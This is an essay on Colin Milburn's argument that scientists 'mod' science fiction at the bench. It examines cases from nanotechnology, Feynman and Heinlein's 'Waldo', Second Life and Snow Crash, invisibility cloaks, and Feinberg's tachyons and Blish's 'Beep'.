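# Colin Milburn on science fiction at the laboratory bench

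## Milburn's argument and its beginnings in nanotechnology

Colin Milburn is a scholar of literature and science at the University of California, Davis, known for arguing that scientists use science fiction in their research as well as reading it for pleasure. The university lists him as a professor of English, of science and technology studies, and of cinema and digital media, with degrees from Stanford and two Harvard doctorates, both dated 2005. His main books are *Nanovision* (2008) and *Mondo Nano* (2015), both on nanotechnology, and *Respawn* (2018), on gamers and hackers.

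Milburn works where two academic fields overlap. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how both interact with society. Its researchers interview scientists, spend time in laboratories and read grant proposals. Literature and science, a branch of literary and historical scholarship, studies how writing and scientific work shape each other, usually through close reading. A close reading can show that a research article has the shape of a story without showing that this changed what anyone did at the bench. Much of the criticism of Milburn's early work concerns this limitation.

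### Nanotechnology as a story about the future

Milburn started with nanotechnology, the design and making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Matter behaves differently at that size. A speck of gold a few billionths of a metre across, for example, has a different colour and melting point from a gold bar. Around 2000, the field's promoters were forecasting another industrial revolution. But López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, quotes two prominent promoters in the United States, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, conceding that researchers could make "only rudimentary nanostructures" with some control.

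Milburn's essay "Nanotechnology in the Age of Posthuman Engineering: Science Fiction as Science", published in *Configurations* in 2002, examines writing that linked forecasts about nanotechnology to laboratory work. He called this writing "nanowriting" and included both professional and popular articles in the term. A typical article reports a modest experimental result and then mentions the steps still needed before the field reaches its "full potential". Milburn argues that writers who use this phrase assume the field will get there. Readers who accept that assumption see each small result as progress towards invisible surgical machines in the bloodstream, whether or not anyone knows how to build them.

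Milburn argued that science fiction departs from current scientific thought in a way that transforms the world of the story. Nanowriting imagines a world transformed by machines that nobody has made, so he counted it as science fiction. Since nanotechnology depends on nanowriting, he proposed describing the field as "science (fiction)". His main example was Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised the idea of "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything from common materials.

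Milburn (2008) reused the essay as the first chapter of *Nanovision*, reversing the subtitle to "Science as Science Fiction". Duke University Press states the book's thesis in its strongest form, that nanotechnology's theories, laboratory instruments and research programmes are all "inextricable" from speculative visions and fictional narratives. These are separate claims, and some are much harder to support than others. A research programme consists partly of forecasts, so finding stories in it is not very surprising. Showing that a microscope depends on a story would require evidence about the people who built it.

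In the *Reading List* of *Vector*, the British Science Fiction Association's critical journal, a reviewer of the 2002 essay liked its account of inflated rhetoric but rejected its conclusion. The reviewer wrote that nanotechnologists make science-fictional claims and science fiction features nanotechnology, but that the two differ in source, form, intent and effect. The step from one to the other is indeed weak. Even if science fiction always breaks with current science and transforms its world, it doesn't follow that whatever does so is science fiction. Milburn could define science fiction that way, but then a good deal of prophecy and advertising would also count.

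The reviewer also makes two complaints about Milburn's evidence. Milburn analyzes several articles about nanotechnology closely but never does the same with a science fiction text, so he has nothing to compare them with. The articles he chooses are also general commentary on nanotechnology, yet he treats them as representative of the whole field. This is what the reviewer means by saying that Milburn fails to distinguish the presentation of nanotechnology from its practice.

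The reviewer also caught a misquotation. Milburn quoted Gary Stix, a writer for *Scientific American*, as calling nanowriting a "subgenre of science fiction". In the passage that Vector reprints, Stix seems to be talking about the fiction that Drexler's ideas had inspired, which he thought might draw teenagers towards science as *Star Trek* does. Stix did attack the field's improbable rhetoric, as the reviewer accepts, so the error does little damage to Milburn's account of him. It is more worrying as a sign of how Milburn handles his sources, because the essay relies heavily on paraphrase.

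López had by then supplied some of the missing comparison. Building on Milburn, he looked in *Engines of Creation* for literary devices that critics of science fiction had already named, chiefly the "novum", the invented novelty on which a fictional world is based. Drexler retells the history of technology as the arranging of atoms, from chipped flint to aluminium spaceships. He describes illness as a misarrangement of atoms and treats the protein-making machinery in living cells as proof that molecular machines work. This makes the assembler look like the next item in a series. López found similar narrative structures in a report edited by Roco and Bainbridge, who, unlike Drexler, belonged to the field's mainstream. So Milburn's case about presentation holds up fairly well. But López was still reading texts, and he said he did not mean to question whether nanotechnologists were doing real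 science.

Raulerson (2011) reviewed *Nanovision* in *Science Fiction Studies* under the title *A Poke in the Eye with a Sharp Spike*. He admired its treatment of nanowriting and endorsed its central claim, that science and science fiction influence each other in a relation of "imbrication and symbiosis". But he thought the book paid too little attention to fiction. Apart from a long reading of James Blish's story "Surface Tension", he found that the first half mostly cites novels and stories in passing, and that the later readings "mesh awkwardly" with the theory. He was more concerned about the purpose of science fiction. Nanotechnology's promoters treat it as a store of props to plunder, and he could not tell whether Milburn approved of this or had merely chosen not to contest it. He asked what the point of a Neal Stephenson novel is if a list of frequently asked questions from Drexler's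 Foresight Institute counts as science fiction.

Raulerson cared about the novels and the *Vector* reviewer about science fiction's boundary with science, but both wanted to see a particular story compared with a particular piece of science. Milburn does make one such comparison, and it is the best-known part of his work on the subject.

### Feynman and "Waldo"

On 29 December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at Caltech called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", about controlling matter on a very small scale. Many histories of nanotechnology begin with this talk. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey, 2008) describes in detail a passage about mechanical hands. Workers who handled radioactive material already used these in pairs, with one set copying the movements of the other at a distance. Feynman proposed that the operator's set should control several smaller sets,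 that these should build and control sets smaller still, and so on until a great many tiny hands were manipulating matter on a very small scale. He said, "It is rather a difficult program, but it is a possibility."

Robert Heinlein had published something very like this in 1942. The hero of his story "Waldo" is a disabled inventor who lives in orbit and works through remote-controlled hands named after him. His smallest pair, half an inch across the palm, is too coarse to operate on nerve cells, so he uses it to make a tinier pair, and continues by stages until he has fingers that can handle things too small to see. He controls every size with the same pair of gauntlets, and the magnification of his viewer changes to match. The passage contains little more engineering than that. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 2)* reprints it and calls it an idea and "not a detailed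 plan of any kind".

Milburn took the likeness as a sign that Feynman was developing ideas already current in science fiction. The case that this idea reached him from Heinlein rests on a few conversations. In Soft Machines' *Feynman, Waldo and the Wickedest Man in the World*, the physicist Richard Jones found no evidence that Feynman had read the story, but Feynman's friend Al Hibbs certainly had. Hibbs worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Heinlein's robot hands so impressed him as a tool for space exploration that he wrote a patent application for them, dated 8 February 1958. He later told the writer Ed Regis that he had discussed the device with Feynman in December 1958 and January 1959. The conversation moved on to making things smaller, he said, and Feynman was "delighted" by his suggestion of a miniature surgeon robot.

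For a claim of literary influence, this is decent evidence, with a named go-between, a dated document and a conversation within about a year of the talk. But the recollection came long after the event, and in the words Jones quotes, Hibbs mentions his manipulator and his surgeon but not Heinlein, though Toumey, citing Milburn among others, reports that Hibbs did tell Feynman about the story. Feynman could also have drawn on the nuclear industry, which by 1959 had real remote manipulators, commonly called waldoes. He cited these himself. They did not make smaller manipulators, however, as the devices in both the talk and the story do. If Feynman owed Heinlein anything, it was probably that step, but he could also have thought of it himself. The *Vector* reviewer finds the link intriguing but not nearly as definitive as Milburn seems to think, which is about right.

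Milburn traces the influence one step further back, to Jack Parsons, a rocket engineer and practising occultist who befriended Heinlein in 1942, and wonders whether nanotechnology inherited its air of magic from him. Jones, who had been surprised to find that the plot of "Waldo" depended on magic, enjoyed telling the story but was not sure it meant anything. The evidence from Hibbs concerns mechanical hands and does not support this part of the argument.

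Even if the debt to Heinlein is real, it matters to the history of nanotechnology only if Feynman's talk did. To find out whether it did, Toumey searched the scientific literature for citations of the talk. He found three in the 1960s, four in the 1970s, and fewer than ten in any year before 1992. He then wrote to people behind three developments that most would call crucial: the scanning tunneling microscope, which can image and move single atoms; the atomic force microscope that followed it; and the first deliberate placing of individual atoms, thirty-five of xenon. The four who replied all said that the talk had not influenced their technical work. Heinrich Rohrer, who invented the tunneling microscope with Gerd Binnig, said that neither had heard of the talk until the instrument was widely accepted. Don Eigler, who moved the xenon atoms, had read it years before and went back to it within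 weeks of his first success. He was struck by how closely it matched his own thinking, but still denied that it had affected the technical side of his work.

There is some evidence that the talk had influence. In 1985 Thomas Newman and Fabian Pease of Stanford, who had written a page of Dickens at 1/25,000 scale, wrote to Feynman to collect a $1,000 prize he had offered in the talk. Michael Roukes of Caltech credits the talk with inspiring two decades of his research. Toumey also accepts that influence through conversation leaves no citations, and that there may have been plenty of it at Caltech. But the mechanical hands, the part of the talk with the strongest case for a source in fiction, fared badly. Feynman returned to them in 1983 and said, "I doubt that that's a sensible technique."

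The chemist George Whitesides, one of Toumey's correspondents, thought that most researchers became excited about the nanoscale for their own reasons and then used Feynman to justify their interest. Milburn's study of nanowriting describes this sort of use of Feynman's talk, but it supports only part of the thesis of *Nanovision*. Stories of the future did help to make the case for nanotechnology as a programme. For the main instruments, the testimony of the people who built them counts against Milburn's thesis, at least where the influence is supposed to have come through Feynman's talk. Toumey keeps to the same limit in his praise for the book, reprinted by its publisher, when he calls it the best account there is "of those ideas and words".

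### Scientists as fans

By the time *Nanovision* came out, Milburn was also studying what scientists did with their hands and keyboards. In *Atoms and Avatars*, Milburn (2008) toured the laboratories and universities that had set up in Second Life, an online world whose users build its contents. One tool he found there, which Andrew Lang created in 2007, uses atomic radii and bond angles from chemical databases to build a three-dimensional model of whatever molecule the user requests. Lang named it Orac, after the supercomputer in the British television series *Blake's 7*, and it speaks in the same manner. The name and voice are a fan's joke, and the tool's chemistry does not draw on the series.

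Two years later, Milburn made fans the model for his whole argument in "Modifiable Futures: Science Fiction at the Bench". The paper appeared in September 2010 in *Isis*, a leading journal of the history of science, as part of a group of essays on where the history of science and the field of literature and science converge and diverge. In extracts printed in Near Future Laboratory's design blog post *The Future is a Mod*, Milburn compares daily laboratory work with what fans do. Researchers sample and build on other people's work, reuse tricks from one experiment in another, imitate, and make do with whatever is at hand. He suggests that historians would understand science fiction's part in research better if they saw scientists as "cultural consumers like any culture consumers", and in some cases as fans. Unlike other consumers, scientists have the tools and resources to make fiction "actually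 usable for science". He adds that science also influences science fiction.

Milburn calls the result a mod. In video games, a mod is a new version of a commercial game, made by players who keep the software that runs it but change the maps, the characters or the rules. The new version could not exist without the original, though the company that sold the original may never have imagined it. Milburn applies the word to science, where a researcher takes something from a story, changes what has to be changed and drops the rest.

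Saying that a novel "predicted" or "inspired" an invention leaves out most of the work between the two, and the fact that people usually want only a small part of the story. "Predicted" credits the novelist's foresight and implies that the engineers merely caught up, while "inspired" implies that the influence runs in one direction and stops once the scientist has had the idea. Hibbs, for example, took the remote-controlled hands from "Waldo", left out the beamed energy and the witch-doctor who repairs flying machines, and wrote about the hands as equipment for exploring space. If the idea did reach Feynman this way, he changed it again by asking for hands in enormous numbers. On this view, what each man did with the device matters more than whether Feynman was original.

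The blogger at Near Future Laboratory welcomed the idea partly because it might end the squabbles over who thought of something first. But historians still need dates and documents, because saying that someone modified a story implies that they knew the story, or had heard about it, before they did the work. The resemblance between laboratory work and fan practice also doesn't prove anything about fiction, since cooks and lawyers borrow, imitate and make do too. The comparison shows how a scientist could use a story, but each claim that a scientist did so needs its own evidence.

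By turning to practice, Milburn partly concedes the objection from *Vector*, and his argument is better for it. If scientists have to turn fiction into something usable for science, the two are different, so he no longer needs to claim that nanotechnology simply is science fiction. He is also right to focus on the bench, but whether he has the evidence depends on his cases. He sorts them into blueprint, supplementary and speculative mods. Speculative mods again concern how scientists write about the future. The other two kinds concern things that people built or tried to build, so it is possible to ask the builders, as Toumey did.

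## Three ways laboratories adapt science fiction

### *Snow Crash* and the blueprint mod

In a blueprint mod, someone takes one specific thing from a story and tries to build it, and can ignore the plot, characters and theme. In the extracts at Near Future Laboratory, Milburn describes the builder as "disregarding any necessary integrity or organicity of the fiction". He points to "The Science of..." books and wiki pages, whose writers ask whether the gadgets in a film or television series would work.

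Philip Rosedale, the founder of Linden Lab, made a blueprint mod as a boy. He wanted his bedroom door to slide like the doors in *Star Trek*, so he took it off its hinges, cut a groove through the ceiling from the attic and hung the door from pulleys. Au (2008) tells this story in *The Making of Second Life*. Linden Lab had earlier hired Au to report on life inside its online world, so he knew the people involved but was not a detached observer.

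Milburn's own example is the online world Second Life. Citing *Making Virtual Worlds*, an ethnography of its maker, Linden Lab, he says the company used Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992) as a model. The novel's hero, Hiro Protagonist, enters a shared virtual world called the Metaverse as an avatar, a computer figure that represents him. In a nightclub there, the Black Sun, he sees a virus infect both the owner's computer and the owner's brain, as Murphy and Doherty recount in *Visit the Metaverse and Change Your Mind*. Second Life opened in 2003 with the avatars and the shared world but not the virus. Its users build almost everything by joining simple shapes called "prims", and they own the rights to what they make.

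In a footnote to *Atoms and Avatars*, Milburn reports Rosedale's view that *Snow Crash* crystallised ideas Rosedale already had. Milburn insists that the novel's influence was still enormous, both on the virtual world's vocabulary and on its "imagined community". Users rebuilt the Black Sun and named countless avatars Hiro. Andrew Lang, who made the talking molecule-builder Orac, went by Hiro Sheridan. Even the vocabulary has several sources. Lucasfilm's online world Habitat had avatars in 1986, and "rezzing", the local word for making an object appear, comes from the film *Tron*. The footnote gives good evidence about names and fans, but a blueprint mod has to involve how the thing works, and the footnote offers very little evidence about that.

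Rosedale's own account has been fairly consistent. In 2004 he told Computer Graphics World, in *Fantasy World*, that he had been intrigued from an early age by the possibility of using networked computers to create a new kind of space between people. In 2007 he said that he was already "really intent" on building a virtual world when *Snow Crash* came out, but that the novel described one compellingly and inspired him. Vanderschel (2015) posted this answer to a mailing list to correct Melinda Green, who had worked on Second Life for a couple of years and had called the novel's Metaverse "the inspiration" for it. According to Au, Rosedale's girlfriend gave him the book for his birthday in 1992. By then he had half imagined floating in darkness with a belt of tools, stretching and shaping objects that other people could see and change.

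Inventors have an obvious motive to say they had the idea first, and most of these recollections come from long afterwards. Green may also be right about what people at the company talked about. The design decisions are stronger evidence. In an interview that Glyn Moody quotes on his blog opendotdotdot (2010), Rosedale says that Jane Jacobs's *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* "really informed our design" in 2001 and 2002. Jacobs thought that planned cities fail and that good streets depend on people with different errands running into each other. Rosedale decided that online games such as *EverQuest* were like planned cities and that his users should build their world haphazardly. He drew on another work of non-fiction, *The Mystery of Capital*, for the idea that people would build this way only if they owned what they built.

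So the two most distinctive features of Second Life each have a named source, and neither source is a novel. By Milburn's definition, Jacobs has a better claim than Stephenson to have supplied the blueprint. Nor did the company behave as though it had one. In early 2001, two years after it started work, its handful of staff were still discussing what business they were in. They had a virtual world running on two servers and a prototype of some virtual reality hardware, and Rosedale suggested that they could also sell hamburgers. (One employee took this as a challenge to think afresh.)

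*Snow Crash* has probably mattered more to the companies that came later. Au (2023), in *Making a Metaverse That Matters*, uses "Metaverse" for both Stephenson's original vision and the industry trying to realise it. A company that accepts this definition is working from the novel in a way that Rosedale says he was not.

### Invisibility cloaks and the supplementary mod

In a supplementary mod, researchers start with a fictional device that they cannot build as the story describes it, and look for something scientifically possible that does a similar job. Milburn's example is the work on invisibility by David R. Smith, a physicist at Duke University. Smith's main collaborator on the theory was John Pendry of Imperial College London.

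Their cloak uses a metamaterial, a structure whose small repeated parts bend waves in ways that natural materials do not. An object can normally be detected because it reflects waves and casts a shadow. To hide it, the cloak has to guide waves around it and return them to their original paths on the far side.

Pendry's method starts with a drawing. Kingery, in *Beyond Materials*, compares it to a grid on a sheet of rubber. Suppose that the lines show the straight paths of waves through empty space. Prick the sheet and stretch the pinhole into a wide circle, and the lines near it will curve round the hole and straighten out again beyond it. None of them crosses the hole, so an object placed there never meets a wave. For a circular cloak with inner radius *a* and outer radius *b*, the simplest stretch moves each point at distance *r* from the centre to a new distance

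*r′* = *a* + *r*(*b* − *a*)/*b*.

The centre (*r* = 0) becomes the cloak's inner wall, at radius *a*. The outer edge (*r* = *b*) stays in place, so nothing changes outside the cloak.

A material can guide electromagnetic waves as stretched space would. The equations for the waves keep the same form on the stretched grid if the material in the ring between *a* and *b* has the right electric and magnetic response at every point. Physicists can therefore work out the material's properties from the drawing, a technique called transformation optics. No natural material has these properties, so Smith's team made concentric rings and etched copper patterns on them. The patterns were smaller than the wavelength, so a wave responds to their combined effect, much as light responds to the combined effect of the atoms in glass. Varying the pattern from ring to ring let the team steer the wave gradually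 round the middle.

In October 2006 they reported hiding a small cylinder from microwaves with centimetre-scale wavelengths. The rough device worked in only two dimensions, so a wave arriving from above or below would spoil the effect. It also lost some of the wave's energy and worked in a very narrow range of frequencies. Basic physics partly explains the narrow range. A wave that goes round an object travels further than one that goes straight, but has to come out in step with it, so its crests must move faster than light does in empty space. The crests of a steady wave at a single frequency can do this without breaking any physical law, but a signal that mixes many frequencies cannot.

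Visible light is harder still. Its wavelengths are only hundreds of nanometres (billionths of a metre), so the repeated parts would have to be tens of nanometres across. Smith told the Canadian Press, in a report carried by Slice of SciFi (2006), that they had worked very quickly on the first cloak and that it was "not optimal". According to Duke Today (2009), a new algorithm later let his group design and make a cloak in nine days, rather than the four months the first had taken, and the new cloak worked for a much wider range of waves.

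"Supplementary mod" describes the result well, but it is less clear whether anyone was modifying a story. Kingery interviewed both men about where the cloak came from, and their account begins with materials. In 2000 Smith, then at the University of California, San Diego, tested "just for fun" whether arrangements of wires and rings that Pendry had proposed would bend waves backwards. They did, but *Physical Review Letters* rejected his paper as unimportant. Smith then found a 1968 paper in which the Russian physicist Victor Veselago had worked out how light would behave in such a material, if anyone could make one. He rewrote his abstract using some of Veselago's language, and the journal accepted the paper.

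Smith used a speculation from Veselago's paper in a physics journal, and he can point to the difference it made. Milburn's scheme does not cover this kind of source, although the paper did for Smith roughly what a novel is supposed to do for a scientist who modifies it. It described the consequences of something that did not exist and gave him a way to explain why his result mattered.

The cloak came later, when Smith and Pendry wanted a striking demonstration. Pendry went back to a computer tool he had written in 1996 for changing coordinate systems and realised he could use it to design materials. Smith told Kingery that at some point Pendry proposed using the method for an invisibility cloak. Smith thought Pendry had said it "partially as a joke", but the mathematics worked. Pendry remembers Smith replying, "We have to build this!"

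The joke is the best evidence that fiction had an influence. People joke about invisibility cloaks because they know them from stories, and the joke gave the two men a target. But those stories may not have been science fiction. The Defense Intelligence Agency's technical report *Invisibility Cloaking* opens by discussing millennia of myths, novels and films about invisibility. Armies and spies also have reasons to hide things, and a fellowship programme for the US intelligence community partly funded the 2006 cloak. In the two men's account, the design comes entirely from Pendry's mathematics and the earlier metamaterials.

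Journalists supplied most of the fiction. When the theory paper appeared in May 2006, the Associated Press reported that scientists might be able to "make magic like Harry Potter", in one of several headlines that Glausiusz (2006) collects in *How to Build an Invisibility Cloak*. Markey, in *Invisibility Cloaks For Muggles*, quotes Pendry on keeping light out of "a volume of space" and restates the idea for *Star Trek* fans. According to Duke Magazine's *Weird Science*, Smith told an audience that the team had written in their paper that this was not going to be Harry Potter's cloak. He had hoped that showing the device's limits would calm everyone down, but the coverage grew.

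The coverage did hurry the work at the bench. Kingery writes that with so much attention on the theory, the team knew they would have to act quickly to be the first to build a cloak. Pendry's full design would have taken many months or even years, so they accepted a lower-quality version and finished it in four months. The excitement about Harry Potter probably helped make the first cloak cruder than it might have been, even if he didn't influence the physics. Smith also says that about four years later, many of his undergraduates told him that seeing the cloak on television had inspired them to become engineers.

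### Speculative mods and the end of the grant proposal

In a speculative mod, scientists use the plots and conventions of science fiction to describe where their current work may lead, typically in the closing pages of a paper or in a request for funds. Milburn grants that historians already study forecasts and technical road maps and know that these can act as "scripts" for research. But in the extracts at Near Future Laboratory, he complains that historians have not fully connected such documents with science fiction, which he calls "the predominant mode of speculative narration in the modern era".

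Milburn had quoted many passages of this kind from the literature on nanotechnology. In *Atoms and Avatars* he cites Mihail Roco, a key architect of the US government's nanotechnology programme. Roco wrote in 2001 that work at the nanoscale held the promise of "a new industrial revolution in coming decades", and concluded that "we may be limited only by our ability to imagine". Five years later he still described the field as in "a formative phase". Milburn lists sunscreen, tennis rackets and antimicrobial socks among the products then on sale.

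Roco invents no characters or scenes, and nothing in these passages points to a particular story, though the distance from the socks to the industrial revolution is large. A mining company's prospectus also goes from a modest present to a splendid future. The term "speculative mod" is too broad to be useful if it covers every optimistic forecast.

Milburn's other two examples are stronger because both authors borrow a recognisable device from fiction. In *Daedalus* (1924), the biologist J. B. S. Haldane presents part of his forecast as an essay by a rather dim undergraduate 150 years in the future. The student reports as settled history that scientists produced the first baby grown outside a womb in 1951. Because the student finds artificial birth unremarkable, Haldane can go straight on to its effects on society before the reader can object that it is impossible.

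The inventor Ray Kurzweil does something similar in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge within decades. He interrupts the argument with conversations between himself and invented characters, including a woman named Molly who speaks from both 2004 and 2104. Raulerson credits the book's central term, "Singularity", to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer.

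Neither book is laboratory work, however. Haldane first gave *Daedalus* as a talk to a Cambridge society, and Kurzweil was writing for the general public. The reviewer in *Vector* complained that Milburn studied commentary on nanotechnology instead of research articles, and the complaint applies here too. The two books show that scientists and engineers can write about the future as novelists do. To show that this changed any research, Milburn would need an example of a group that chose a project, or a funder that paid for one, because of such a story.

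*Escaping the Gilded Cage*, an article by Cory Ondrejka of Linden Lab, comes a little closer. Its abstract, which Nova (2004) posted under the title *[Space and Place] Virtual World/Real World Relationships*, opens by claiming that since science fiction first awoke people to the idea of shared virtual spaces, "technology has been chasing this dream". Ondrejka's company was trying to build such a space, so his story about the future had some connection with what its programmers did next. But the article's proposals concern economics and law, and he wanted to use players' creativity to make the virtual world grow. Much like Rosedale, he used science fiction to state his goal but drew the means of reaching it from elsewhere.

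### Telling a mod from a comparison

The three kinds overlap. Ondrejka's article is a speculative mod, but he worked for Linden Lab, whose Second Life is Milburn's main example of a blueprint mod. Second Life could also count as a supplementary mod, because Stephenson's characters put on goggles to enter the Metaverse, while Linden Lab gave up its virtual reality hardware and settled for ordinary screens. The distinction between blueprint and supplementary mods depends on what people believe they can build, and that changes. Veselago's critics thought his material so unachievable that some accused him of writing about it just to get a publication, but 32 years later Smith had one in his laboratory. The labels work better for what someone did with a story at a particular moment than for whole projects. This is a small problem for Milburn, who doesn't need the kinds to be exclusive.

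Comparisons added afterwards are a bigger problem for Milburn, because they can look exactly like mods. In Nextgov's *Secretly Wish You Could Be Invisible?* (2017), a member of the cloaking team explains that physicists don't need to warp space, because they can use the idea of warping it to design a material. The writer adds that the cloak makes light flow "exactly as it might around a cloaked Romulan ship", a reference to *Star Trek*. The article appeared eleven years after the experiment, and in Smith and Pendry's account the mathematics came first. But anyone who read only the article would see a clear example of a supplementary mod, in which scientists replace the impossible part of the fiction with something possible.

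For an invention to be a real mod, its maker must have known the story beforehand. Rosedale meets this condition, since he had *Snow Crash* seven years before he started the company. Knowing the story proves little on its own, because almost everyone in computing or physics has seen some *Star Trek*. The evidence is stronger if the invention shares a detail with the story that its maker could not easily have found elsewhere, such as Heinlein's mechanical hands that make smaller hands, or a bedroom door that slides on pulleys. Invisibility in general is too common an idea to count.

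The most useful test of a story's influence is whether the builders would have acted differently without it, and in the case of Second Life it seems they would not have. From 2005, malicious users released objects that copied themselves until they overloaded the servers. In November 2006 a plague of gold rings from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* spread to all of Linden Lab's more than 2,700 servers, and the company had to shut users out while it cleaned up. Its staff called such objects "grey goo", after Drexler's scenario in which tiny self-copying machines consume the world, and they called their defence the "grey goo fence". Milburn treats this vocabulary as part of the evidence that Second Life's residents were living out the ideas of nanotechnology. But a company whose servers keep crashing will try to stop the copying whatever it calls the problem.

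Interviews can only partly answer such a question. Rosedale gains if people think the idea was his, and a company can gain from being associated with a famous novel. Smith is a better witness on the cloak than most inventors would be, because he argued against the comparison with Harry Potter even though it made him famous. Records from before the publicity would be better evidence than either man's memory. Al Hibbs's 1958 patent application is such a record for the mechanical hands. The equivalents would be design notes from 2001 and 2002 for Second Life, and Pendry and Smith's emails from before May 2006, when the headlines began, for the cloak.

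## Gerald Feinberg, tachyons and planning for the future

In *Ahead of Time*, Milburn (2019) gives an example missing from his speculative mods: a scientist who chose a research problem because of a story. The scientist is Gerald Feinberg (1933–1992), a physicist at Columbia University who named hypothetical faster-than-light particles "tachyons". Feinberg was a respected theorist. In 1958 he predicted the muon neutrino, which colleagues at Columbia detected four years later. The blog post *Gerald Feinberg and The Prometheus Project* (2021) adds that he went to school with Sheldon Glashow and Steven Weinberg, who both later won the Nobel Prize. He was also a devoted reader of science fiction.

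### Particles with imaginary mass

In special relativity, an object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has energy

*E* = *mc*²/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. As *v* approaches *c*, the square root shrinks towards zero and the energy grows without limit, so nothing can push an ordinary object up to the speed of light. Above that speed, the number under the root is negative. The energy then comes out as a multiple of *i*, the square root of −1, and nobody could measure an energy like that.

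Bilaniuk, Deshpande and Sudarshan (1962), in *"Meta" Relativity*, found a way round both obstacles five years before Feinberg published. A particle that was already moving faster than light when it came into existence would never have to cross the barrier, and its energy would be a real number if its mass were imaginary. Write the mass as *m* = *i*μ, where μ is an ordinary positive number, and let the particle move at 2*c*. The square root is √(1 − 4) = *i*√3, the two factors of *i* cancel, and

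*E* = *i*μ*c*²/(*i*√3) = μ*c*²/√3 ≈ 0.58μ*c*².

The mass *m* can be imaginary because it is the mass of an object at rest, and a tachyon is never at rest, so nobody could measure its rest mass directly. A tachyon would speed up as it lost energy. At 3*c*, for example, its energy would be only about 0.35μ*c*². Slowing one down to *c* would take infinite energy, so it couldn't cross the barrier from its side either.

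The harder problem is time. Suppose that a tachyon leaves atom A and reaches atom B after a time *t*. An observer moving in the same direction at a speed *w*, below *c*, measures the interval as

*t′* = *t*(1 − *wv*/*c*²)/√(1 − *w*²/*c*²).

For an ordinary particle this is always positive. For a tachyon at 2*c*, it becomes negative once the observer moves faster than *c*/2, and that observer sees the particle reach B before it leaves A. The tachyon's energy changes by the same factor, so it is also negative for this observer. If people could exchange messages with tachyons, a reply might arrive before the original message was sent and stop the sender from sending it.

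Bilaniuk and colleagues dealt with the reversed time and the negative energy together. They proposed that the moving observer should describe the same events as a faster-than-light particle with positive energy going from B to A. The two observers then disagree about which atom emitted the tachyon, but neither sees anything travel backward in time. Physicists now often call their proposal the Feinberg reinterpretation principle, although Feinberg's article in Scientific American (1970) credits Bilaniuk and colleagues.

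Feinberg used the principle to avoid paradox. He argued that someone who built a detector for tachyons from the future would naturally describe it as emitting tachyons spontaneously. Nobody could fully control when a tachyon was produced or absorbed, so tachyons could not carry reliable signals forward or backward in time.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought this "a bold finesse from an empty hand". He wrote a reply with David Book and William Newcomb, *The Tachyonic Antitelephone* (1970). In its main example, which Benford retells in *Time and Timescape*, Shakespeare transmits *Hamlet* by tachyon to Francis Bacon, who receives it at an earlier date. An observer may insist that Bacon's machine was the transmitter, but that doesn't make Bacon the author, and Shakespeare can sign the play. So reinterpretation might work for a single particle but not for a message. The argument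 did not persuade Bilaniuk, who still held in his 2009 memoir, *Tachyons*, that tachyons do not violate causality.

### What "Beep" gave Feinberg

James Blish's story "Beep", which *Galaxy Science Fiction* printed in February 1954, is about messages of this kind. The "Dirac communicator" delivers them instantly, but each comes with an irritating beep. Dana Lje, a video commentator, discovers that the beep consists of every Dirac message that anyone has ever sent or will send, all arriving at once. Anyone who can separate the messages can learn about the future. A government organisation called the Service learns to do this and sends agents to make sure the events it has heard about take place.

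The evidence that "Beep" started Feinberg's research comes from Benford, who gave two versions. In 1993 Benford wrote that when he last met Feinberg, Feinberg reminded him that the idea "had appealed to him" because of the story. In the 1995 version, which Milburn quotes, "Beep" inspired Feinberg to start thinking about tachyons, and he set out to see whether the communicator was theoretically possible. Milburn's abstract says that Feinberg "recalled" this, but Milburn cites Benford's memory of what Feinberg said. Benford's memory for dates is also unreliable, since he dates Feinberg's naming of tachyons to the early 1960s instead of 1967.

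Feinberg had a reason to remember things this way. Milburn observes in a footnote that by linking his interest to a story from 1954, Feinberg implied that he had started before Bilaniuk and his colleagues, and before a paper that Sho Tanaka published in 1960. Feinberg's 1967 paper cites these predecessors in its first footnote, along with a work that readers could not look up, "G. Feinberg (unpublished)". Milburn doesn't take the point further, but it deserves more than a footnote because his main source is repeating what Feinberg told him.

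An earlier source, Time's *Physics: Exceeding the Speed Limit* from February 1969, gives some support for the date. It reported that Feinberg had begun questioning Einstein's limit more than ten years before, though the magazine presumably got this from Feinberg. It also gave a different motive, his dislike of the thought that people might never get far from the solar system. That sounds like a science fiction reader's motive, but it concerns starships, whereas "Beep" is about messages.

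Feinberg could also have heard the idea over lunch. Bilaniuk and colleagues begin their paper by calling faster-than-light particles one of physicists' favourite topics of lunchtime conversation. Above this they print the start of a limerick about a lady named Bright who travelled faster than light. In the full version, she gets home the previous night. The limerick was already an old joke, and it makes the same connection between speed and time travel that makes "Beep" relevant to tachyons.

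Still, "Beep" probably helped to attract Feinberg to the problem, since he could have claimed an early start without mentioning Blish, though he may have told the version that Benford, a science fiction writer, would most enjoy. But the story contributed little to the physics. By 1962 other people had published the imaginary mass and the reinterpretation, and had promised a treatment in field theory, which Feinberg produced in 1967. Without "Beep", physicists would probably have studied the same particles under the earlier name of "meta" particles. Feinberg concluded that the communicator would not work as Blish described it, which answered the question that Benford says he started with.

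Feinberg explained that he had chosen the new name in anticipation of the particles' possible discovery, and Milburn calls this a way of "staking claims on the future". The name was a success even though nobody found a tachyon. Time described the particle as Feinberg's "conception", and a Physics FAQ from the 1990s credits him with introducing tachyons into physics.

### Reasoning "as if"

Milburn is more interested in how people in the story reason than in the gadget. The Service has evidence that the future is fixed, yet it acts as if events might not happen without its help. Milburn sees a similar attitude in Feinberg, who did not claim that tachyons existed but worked out what would follow if they did, and left experimenters to find out whether they did. An unproved idea can help science by prompting experiments, even if it turns out to be false. Milburn argues that "Beep" gave Feinberg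 a model of this "as if" reasoning and strengthened his confidence in it.

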